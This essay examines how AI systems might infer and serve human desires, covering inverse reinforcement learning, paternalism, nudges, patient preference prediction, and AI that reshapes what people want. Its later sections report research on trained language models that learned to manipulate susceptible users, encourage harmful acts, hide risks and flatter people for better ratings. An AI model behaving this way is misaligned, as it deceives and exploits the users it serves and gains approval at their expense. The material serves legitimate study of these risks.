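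The replies to Parfit's drug example don't work for Forrester's operation. The addict regrets the addiction, so global desires count against it. But someone who has had the operation wants everything that has happened to them, including the operation. They also feel good about whatever happens, so they aren't merely driven towards things that hold no appeal.

A defender could accept only changes that coherently extend a person's present desires, which would rule out such a sudden transformation. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones they had at five, and that having no desires at all is perfectly coherent. It also objects that the rule gives a reason not to enter the machine without showing that life is any worse inside it, since someone who had lived there from the start would still have more fulfilled desires than anyone outside.

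Forrester gives a fulfilled desire more weight the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be desired by that person. Wanting all the world's injustice is not fitting, so fulfilling that desire adds little to the person's good. This result is sensible, but it means that a person's good no longer depends only on their own attitudes. A committed desire theorist can instead accept that the operation is beneficial and try to explain away our reluctance. Perhaps we are reluctant because real lethargy usually ends in misery, which the operation rules out.

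Forrester's solution seems more convincing, but a designer would still have to say which desires are fitting, and observing behaviour won't help with that. Someone who has had the operation has no reason to do one thing rather than another, so a reward of zero everywhere would explain their behaviour. Fulfilled desires may still be a good guide for a machine that can only fetch snacks, but they are a much worse goal for one that can also change what people want, as some AI systems may already do.

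### Which quantity would IRL recover?

IRL learns from choices, and people don't always choose what they find most attractive. Heathwood gives the example of you and a friend with one slice of pizza left. You crave it, but you say you are full and let your friend have it. Your choice shows that you preferred to give the slice away, and an IRL program would assign that option the higher reward. But eating the slice appealed to you more, so on Heathwood's theory you gave up some of your own well-being. Choices are easier to measure than attraction, but Heathwood notes that this is no evidence that they reveal the kind of desire that matters for well-being.

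Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Wanting depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they licked their lips as normal rats do when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce wanting but not liking. Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system over-react for years, so that addicts want a drug more and more without liking it any better.

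In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt no effect from either and said both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. An IRL program applied to their choices would infer a reward for the low dose, although the users didn't enjoy it or know they were choosing it.

It is less clear how far this applies outside addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes such cases as exceptions, many of them involving artificial interference with dopamine. The worker probably both wants and likes doughnuts. But if seeing the box makes the worker want a doughnut more without making it more enjoyable, the estimated advantage of 1.39 overstates how much more the worker enjoys doughnuts.

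In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Butlin considers whether a machine should look beneath people's choices for the brain's own reward function. Here, unlike in IRL, the term means a person's innate tendency to treat certain things as rewarding when learning what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewarding from the start, while people have to learn to value books or a particular friendship.

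Butlin proposes testing any set of values that an AI system might aim at by asking whether a life that scored highly on them would be good for the person. He checks such a life against the goods on philosophers' objective lists. A life rich in innate reward would include plenty of food, little physical suffering, and real friendships if social rewards depend on them. It may also include knowledge and achievement, though less obviously. Psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn and explore for their own sake, and some researchers think this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding.

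He also gives reasons for pessimism. The brain generates its reward signals internally, so electrical stimulation might produce a life of very high reward with nothing good in it. The relationship between reward and pleasure is uncertain, and if they are the same thing, life in Nozick's machine would score highly. People may also have several reward functions, since the brain uses more than one system to learn values, or they may have none, if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice. The worry about stimulation is especially serious when a powerful machine is involved, because producing the reward signal might be easier for it than producing the friendship that normally causes the signal.

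de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, suggests separating the signal from the goal. Reward signals would then be evidence about what the mind is really trying to achieve, as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. On this view an artificially produced signal is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know where it comes from. Reflection can also correct a value directly, as when someone reads how many calories a doughnut contains and wants it less. But learning from the signals alone fails if they are systematically misleading. If the worker's underlying goal is to eat healthily and the signal responds to sugar, years of experience may never correct the habit, and a program that learned from the worker's choices would infer a reward for sugar.

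## When does acting on an inferred need become paternalism?

Suppose the machine infers that the office worker wants to eat less sugar and that the doughnuts are lapses. It could suggest fruit, deliver fruit unless the worker asks for something else, hide the doughnuts, or refuse to order any. Few people would mind a suggestion, but many would resent a refusal even if the machine were right. They would probably call the machine paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with the worker's choices without consent for the worker's own good.

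In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact analysis. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy
- X does this without Y's consent
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

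A machine that acts on unexpressed needs will usually meet the second condition, which applies whether or not the person has refused, and even if they don't know that anything is happening. Hiding the doughnuts to save the employer money may be worse, but it isn't paternalism because it fails the third condition.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin imagines a wife who hides her own sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband can't take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she has taken away any freedom that was his.

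Grill (2012), in the encyclopedia entry *Paternalism*, describes two kinds of interference: removing some of a person's options and deciding in the person's place. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that the wrong lies in deciding for someone, because paternalists substitute their own supposedly better judgement for that person's. This explains why honest persuasion isn't paternalistic, since the listener still decides, and why withholding information can be, even if every option stays open.

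### Mill's objection

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* contrasts this with the view of General Hershey, who ran the American military draft and thought that "a fellow should be compelled to become better".

Grill explains that Mill had several reasons for opposing paternalism. People know their own interests best and care most about them. Making choices develops a person's character, and different ways of living show others what is possible. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Mill was too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests, because they overlook consequences and act on passing desires. A machine with years of data about someone might weaken Mill's first reason further, but it would not affect the others. For example, someone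 whose machine always chooses correctly still gets no practice in choosing.

Mill did allow interference when a person might not know the danger. If someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and we can't warn them because we don't share a language, we may hold them back. A soft paternalist would do this only to find out whether the person knows about the damage, and would then let them cross if they still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop a person who knows the danger and accepts it.

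Paternalists also differ over whether they may correct people's ends or only their means. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, making the driver wear a seat belt serves the driver's own end. Dworkin calls someone who would interfere only in this way a weak paternalist. A strong paternalist would also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in their hair to safety. IRL appeals to weak paternalists because it seems to offer a way to find out what a person's ends are.

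### Four ways to act on the same guess

Suppose the worker has not consented to any of the four acts, and the machine's only aim is the worker's good. Whether each act is paternalistic then depends on whether it interferes.

| What the machine does | Does it interfere? |
|---|---|
| Suggests fruit | No, if the suggestion is honest and easy to ignore |
| Delivers fruit unless the worker asks for a doughnut | Possibly, depending on how easy it is to switch and whether the worker knows about the setting |
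| Hides the doughnuts | Yes, because the worker can't choose what they can't find |
| Refuses to order a doughnut | Yes, if ordering snacks is the machine's job, though the worker can see what is happening |

Defaults are the most disputed case. A machine that delivers snacks has to deliver something when the worker gives no instruction, and people tend to keep whatever arrives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hidden influence may limit someone's autonomy if they would reject it on finding out, so that it would stop working. The machine should therefore tell the worker about the default and the reason for it. The default may still work after this disclosure. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when people knew it had been chosen for its effect.

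Refusing to order a doughnut may seem mild if there is a bakery across the street, since the worker can get one there in a few minutes. But if the worker is housebound and the machine does all the shopping, the same refusal removes the option. Grill notes that there is no clear line between making a choice harder and preventing it. Hiding the doughnuts may restrict the worker less than refusing to order them, but it is harder to object to because the worker may never find out.

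The machine's reason for refusing to order a doughnut matters too. Refusing corrects the worker's means if the worker is trying to cut down on sugar, but it overrides the worker's end if they know what doughnuts do and think they are worth it. Cholbi considers overriding an end generally worse, because people's ends are more central to who they are than their methods of pursuing them. Cholbi also thinks paternalism is a strong reason against an act but not always a decisive one. A soft paternalist could program the machine to delay an order just long enough to warn the worker that today's doughnuts contain nuts, then place it if the worker still wants one.

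### From inference to override

A machine could get from the worker's record to a locked snack cupboard by the following argument:

1. The worker's goal is to eat less sugar.
2. On eight mornings out of ten, the worker takes a doughnut, which doesn't serve that goal.
3. The doughnuts are therefore mistakes.
4. Correcting the mistakes therefore serves the worker.

The third step depends on the behavioural model. If the machine assumes that the worker wants fruit but often gives in to temptation, it will count eight mistakes in ten mornings. If it assumes that the worker wants doughnuts but sometimes slips, it will count the two pieces of fruit as mistakes. If it assumes that the worker likes some variety, it will count none.

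The argument can also be circular. To infer the goal of eating less sugar from the record alone, a machine must assume that the doughnuts are lapses, so it can't then use that goal to prove that they are.

Even when a system has correctly inferred a person's goal, not every departure from that goal is a mistake. Someone can want to eat less sugar and also want a doughnut with colleagues. Eight doughnuts in ten days may even be a success for a worker who used to eat two a day.

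The fourth step needs the moral premise that knowing someone's goal gives you the authority to enforce it. Suppose a colleague knows that the worker wants to save money and keeps wasting it, so the colleague takes £20 from the worker's wallet and pays it into the worker's savings account. The colleague may be right about both the goal and the mistake, but most people would say that the colleague had no authority to take the money.

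Some consequentialists would accept paternalistic interference whenever it does more good than harm. Followers of Immanuel Kant often reject it completely because they think it treats an adult as a mere means to their own good. Anyone who takes neither view needs to explain what gives someone the authority to interfere, since inferring a person's needs more accurately doesn't confer it.

The first three steps often justify a milder response. If the worker has underestimated how much sugar is in a doughnut, the machine can say so. If the worker knows but struggles to resist, the machine can offer to help and wait for an answer.

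### The same dispute in economics

Economists have argued about a similar inference for more than twenty years. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) identifies three camps in the response to research on human error. Coercive paternalists think the research strengthens the case for bans and mandates. Libertarian paternalists prefer "nudges" such as warnings and automatic enrolment, which influence people but leave them free to choose. Antipaternalists reject both positions.

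The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudges famous. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager notices that customers take more of whatever is displayed prominently. Any arrangement will influence them, so Thaler and Sunstein recommend the one that makes the customers "better off, as judged by themselves". But the customers' choices change with the display, so the manager can't tell from them which arrangement that is. Thaler and Sunstein therefore refer to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, a standard close to the idealised desires of the previous section.

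*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines methods that treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The paper calls this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In one proposal, from 2001, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks, but whose answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model that includes common biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, then sets the biases to zero and uses the remaining preferences to choose. This method is very close to IRL with a model of human error.

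Infante and colleagues argue that inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice is the mistake. They cite a 1998 experiment in which workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch. The pattern looks irrational because the time of choosing is a poor reason to eat differently next week, but it doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the rational choice.

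Defaults create the same difficulty for the machine. Suppose it delivers one item by default. When this isn't what the worker would have taken from the table, the worker swaps it half the time and otherwise eats it. The Boltzmann rule, with β = 1 as before, then gives these estimates:

| Arrangement | Doughnuts | Fruit | Inferred advantage of a doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the table | 8 | 2 | 1.39 |
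| Doughnut by default | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Fruit by default | 4 | 6 | −0.41 |

A machine that had seen only the last record would infer that the worker prefers fruit. An economist could correct for the worker's inertia and get back to 1.39, but this assumes the table's layout was neutral. If the doughnuts stood in front of the fruit, the layout influenced the worker's choice too.

Even perfect reasoning might not settle what a person wants. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man whose choices in the cafeteria depend on the display, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except for having Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner's choice might still depend on where the cream cake stood on the counter, because knowing everything about the cake doesn't obviously settle how much to want it. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification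 assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of human psychology, although nobody has explained how such an agent would form its preferences.

A reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends preference purification without relying on the doubtful psychology of an inner rational agent. It relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But always choosing the apple and always choosing the Mars bar are equally consistent, so a machine can't work out which to bring from coherence alone.

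People may not have a hidden preference to find. Most value both health and pleasure, but few have had to decide whether they prefer a slightly longer life or one with more good food. They work out the balance as they make choices, and it depends partly on which choices they face.

Some mistakes are still clear. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants gin and is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity is probably making a mistake.

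Small choices can add up to something the person clearly doesn't want. One bowl of salty crisps makes almost no difference to the risk of a heart attack, but thousands of bowls may. Governments can respond by promoting things that help with nearly any plan of life, such as health and income, without claiming to know each citizen's deepest preferences. This justification is more modest than the one a machine would have if it knew what a particular person wanted.

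### Choice engines

AI could fit its advice to each person, unlike a cafeteria display, which is the same for everyone. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose when they lack information or are prone to bias. For someone buying a fridge, such a system might add ten years of electricity costs to each model's price and list the cheapest overall first. The aim is to reduce "internalities", the harm people do to their future selves. Sunstein wants choice engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a great deal of freedom to choose, because people care about different things.

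Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while helping them overcome their biases. He accepts that companies or governments could use the engines to deceive people or exploit their weaknesses, and calls for legal safeguards.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects to choice engines even when they work as intended. An engine that steers people towards what they would choose without bias needs a definition of bias. A late-night snack might be a failure of self-control or a pleasure worth having, and the engine classifies it as one or the other before the user sees any options. The essay also argues that Mill valued choosing because it exercises people's judgement. Being able to opt out is little protection for people who no longer practise the judgement they need to decide when to opt out.

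As evidence, the Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. The study shows that help can get in the way of learning, though solving exam questions is different from deciding what matters to you.

The objection is weak for fridges and electricity tariffs, where most buyers would gladly let a choice engine do the arithmetic and would lose little. It is much stronger for careers, medical treatment and relationships, because working out what you want is a large part of those decisions. A choice engine could leave more of the judgement to users by showing which assumptions put an option at the top and letting them change those assumptions.

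### Predicting what a patient would choose

Doctors often have to act on wishes that a patient can't express. When an adult loses the capacity to decide, a relative usually decides for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many countries the relative must make the decision the patient would have made, even if the relative thinks another would be better. This standard is called substituted judgement.

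Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their relatives tried to guess their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the relatives were right about 68% of the time. Relatives whom the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

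Shalowitz and colleagues compared the relatives' predictions with a simple rule, which predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. The rule used no information about the individual patients, but it did as well as their relatives because most people want the same thing in these situations.

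More sophisticated predictors have not yet done much better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first one built with machine learning, which used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped with up to 70.6% accuracy, and did better than their partners. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted treatment choices with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues later noted in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the 70% figure came from data in which people's preferences were very similar. It remained unclear whether language models could predict the choices of people who differ from the average.

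High accuracy figures can also overstate a predictor's skill. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and relatives on imagined strokes. The relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a drug that dissolves blood clots, but 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right more often. Across all four scenarios, the relatives agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

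Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and train a language model on a patient's own writings and records. This would answer the complaint that predictions based on other people ignore the patient's own reasons. They haven't finished and tested a prototype, but they cite a study outside medicine in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart.

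Such predictions are hard to check because the patient can't confirm them. Even patients who recover may no longer want what they wanted before the illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, so any earlier prediction may be out of date.

Better predictions of what patients would choose wouldn't settle who should decide for them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives should decide how to use it. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on a guess about what the patient would choose. Some interviewees also worried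 that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

When a patient is unconscious, someone has to guess what they would want, and a more accurate predictor would probably bring the decision closer to their wishes. A competent patient has already chosen, so a predictor that overruled them would replace their choice with a guess. Yet the usual argument for predictors is that relatives are stressed and biased, and patients can be too. People are more likely to accept an operation if the doctor says 90% of patients survive than if the doctor says 10% die. A hospital that cared only about accuracy might therefore claim to know what a frightened patient "really" wants.

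Competent patients have authority over their own bodies, even when they choose badly, so a doctor should not overrule a patient's choice because of a prediction, however accurate. The prediction can still be useful to the patient. If a patient who has always wanted every possible treatment suddenly declines one, the doctor can ask what has changed, explain the risks in different words, and then accept the answer.

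### When there is a case for stepping in

Sometimes people can't use that authority, or have good reasons to lend it to someone else. In an emergency there may be no time to ask. If a pill dispenser holds back a second dose until it has checked whether the patient remembers taking the first, it does what Mill would do at the bridge. Dworkin suggests that people who know they could become depressed might all agree to short-term measures to prevent suicide, find out whether someone is ill, and try to treat them. These cases support a pause and a check more clearly than a permanent ban.

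Addiction may justify more intervention. One argument is that restricting a person's choices now can protect their ability to choose later, which is roughly why Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. An addict's behaviour also seems to be poor evidence of what they want, since cocaine users have kept pressing a button for a dose they called worthless. But a machine shouldn't diagnose addiction only from how often someone does something, because it would then treat people who drink tea every day as addicts. Repeated failed attempts to stop are better evidence.

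Children are a different case. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child isn't making a mistake, since the chocolate is delicious and the child can't yet understand the reasons against eating it. The parent has authority because they are responsible for someone too young to decide, not because they have discovered that the child really wants something else. That responsibility doesn't give a machine any authority of its own, though the machine may act on the parent's behalf. Nor does it justify treating adults the same way.

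The most useful case for designers is a person who asks in advance to be overruled. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be freed. Grill says that philosophers regard the crew's refusal either as not paternalism, because Odysseus had consented, or as a special case of it. The worker could similarly tell the machine to bring fruit on weekdays, even if they ask for a doughnut in the morning.

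It is less clear how long such an instruction should bind. Volunteers in medical research can withdraw at any time, but an instruction that the worker could cancel at the first craving would be useless. One compromise is to delay cancellation. If the worker cancels on Monday morning, the machine still brings fruit that day and takes doughnut orders again on Tuesday.

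## What if the machine changes the desires it is trying to learn?

Standard IRL assumes that the worker has one fixed reward function, so more observations should bring the estimate closer to it. Suppose the machine brings a doughnut every morning for a month, and the worker gets used to starting the day with something sweet. The machine then leaves the choice to the worker for 20 mornings, and the worker takes a doughnut on 19. With β = 1, the doughnut's estimated advantage is now ln 19, or about 2.94, up from 1.39. Both figures may be right for their time, and the machine caused the difference, but an IRL program would treat 2.94 as a correction of the earlier figure.

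If designers score a machine on the worker's satisfaction, it can raise its score by bringing what the worker wants or by making the worker want things that are easier to provide. A learning algorithm may find the second method without being programmed to, while searching for behaviour that scores well. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. The desire machine changed desires with an operation, but a month of prompt deliveries might have a similar, milder effect.

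### A reward function that can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and three colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. Their model keeps the states S and the machine's actions A, and adds or changes three parts:

- Θ, the set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates an outcome, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
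- R_θ(s,a,s′), the reward for a step as someone in cognitive state θ would rate it.
- T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a), the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the machine's action.

In an assistance game, θ also describes what the person wants but never changes, whereas here the machine's action can change it. Carroll and colleagues say that a machine influences someone if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing. The machine has an incentive to influence the person if every policy that maximises its score does so.

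Making θ part of the state helps the machine predict what the worker will want tomorrow, but it doesn't settle which θ to judge the result by. The worker may rate the same ten mornings differently when wanting fruit than when wanting doughnuts.

### Whose preferences should count?

Suppose the worker starts out wanting fruit and would eat it every day if the machine did nothing. To this worker, fruit is worth 2 and a doughnut −1. A doughnut today makes the worker want doughnuts tomorrow, and a doughnut is then worth 5 and fruit 0. Fruit today makes the worker want fruit tomorrow. Over ten mornings, without discounting, four possible objectives give these totals:

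| Preferences that judge each morning | Fruit every day | Doughnut every day | The machine brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: those the worker started with | 20 | −10 | Fruit |
| Current: those the worker has that morning | 20 | −1 + 9 × 5 = 44 | Doughnuts |
| Final: those the worker ends up with | 20 | 50 | Doughnuts |
| Privileged: those the designer picks, here wanting fruit | 20 | −10 | Fruit |

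Under current preferences, the machine accepts one bad morning in return for nine very good ones. Under final preferences, the bad morning doesn't count, because by the end the worker approves of all ten doughnuts. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems already in use resemble these two objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise current preferences. RLHF is closer to final preferences, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them.

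The totals also make sense only if a 5 from one set of desires and a 2 from the other are on the same scale, and behaviour alone can't establish that. If the craved doughnut were worth only 1, the current-preference total for doughnuts would fall to 8 and the machine would bring fruit.

Following initial preferences seems to give the right answer in this example, but it can also block a welcome change. The same numbers could describe a machine that chooses between leaving the worker alone (in place of bringing fruit) and urging the worker to take a walk (in place of bringing a doughnut). The worker dislikes being urged at first, then comes to love walking and is glad of the reminder. A machine that follows initial preferences would never suggest a walk. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two mathematically identical stories. In one, an AI system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist,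 and in the other, an AI trainer gets a tired woman to exercise. Many people would judge the two cases differently, so no rule based only on the numbers can match their judgement in both.

Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is. Privileging one set of preferences over the others can have the same fault, and someone has to choose which set.

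Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious objective, under which the machine may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. This rules out the doughnuts, since the worker who wants fruit rates them at −10 instead of 20, but it also rules out the walks for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only option left.

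Shortening the machine's planning horizon isn't a reliable solution. Under current preferences, creating the craving raises the total only if the machine plans at least three mornings ahead, so a shorter horizon removes that incentive. But some influence brings an immediate gain and does its damage later. Clickbait, for instance, gets more clicks today but makes people trust the site less tomorrow, so only a system that plans beyond today has a reason to avoid it.

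### What clicks show about wants

Even if a system never changes anyone's desires, it can learn the wrong ones from what people click on. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, such as a video, the considered side is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, which then goes on to the next item whatever the considered side wants. An item is worth v on average while the considered side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. This gives

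expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the considered side wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. Every item after that leaves the user worse off by 1.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
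| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the considered side stays away. A site that adjusts p to get the longest visits will therefore stop just short of that point, where the user gains nothing. You can't see the problem from the length of a visit, because if better videos had kept the considered side interested for 14 items, with p = 0, the benefit would have been 7 instead of 1.

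Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the site is trying to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed. They also assume that the user's real preferences are those of the considered side. That is a value judgement, and someone who thinks an idle evening of videos was well spent might reject it.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what a feed selected with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets, and a browser extension collected the first ten it would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed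 in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings varied). But they rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and its choices made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed.

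Asking people what they want also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the participants' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But the re-ranking achieved this mainly by removing tweets from the other political side, and the feed contained about as much hostility towards that side as before.

The study is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want. It doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's lasting preferences, because it measured each person's reaction to particular tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on users' hostility to political opponents.

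### Do AI assistants change what people want?

AI assistants can influence people more directly, since they can discuss a decision with someone who is still making it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave them a good experience if they did it, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to encourage these users and leave out the risks, which improved its ratings by changing what they chose to do.

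In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who seemed easy to influence, while giving the others normal advice. This happened even when only 2% of users seemed easy to influence. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others. No real people took part, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

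Studies of real users have found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a more critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, so training on such ratings would reward flattery.

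Longer trials suggest that people's preferences can shift as well as their judgements. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans who either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. Participants preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The flattered group also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them to continue with, and many said it had understood them best.

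In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted more or less eager to form a relationship. On a 100-point scale, people found the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, their sadness when conversations ended grew, mostly in the final week, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This resembles, in a much milder form, the split between wanting and liking in research on addiction. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the eager versions after a month.

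The best evidence about regret comes from conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Each severe form of this risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

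In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that seemed not to reflect their own values, and these users often showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A developer therefore can't rely on users' regret to reveal the harm. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed any regret that came after a conversation ended.

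### Advice, education and manipulation

Good advice can also change what people want, which is a good objection to any rule that forbids influence. A music teacher hopes that pupils will come to love pieces that bore them now, and a doctor may persuade a patient to care more about exercise. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the main benefit of an AI tutor or therapist, and Sharma and colleagues do not count a change in behaviour, or deference to someone else's advice, as harmful in itself.

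But the reply doesn't show that every change is acceptable. A teacher who gave everyone top marks might have satisfied pupils, and we would still say that the teaching had failed. A machine trained only on satisfaction has no other standard, so it will favour whichever change in desires raises its score, whether or not the person has good reason to change. An assistant can avoid manipulation without being cold, since, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out, it can be supportive and still offer criticism.

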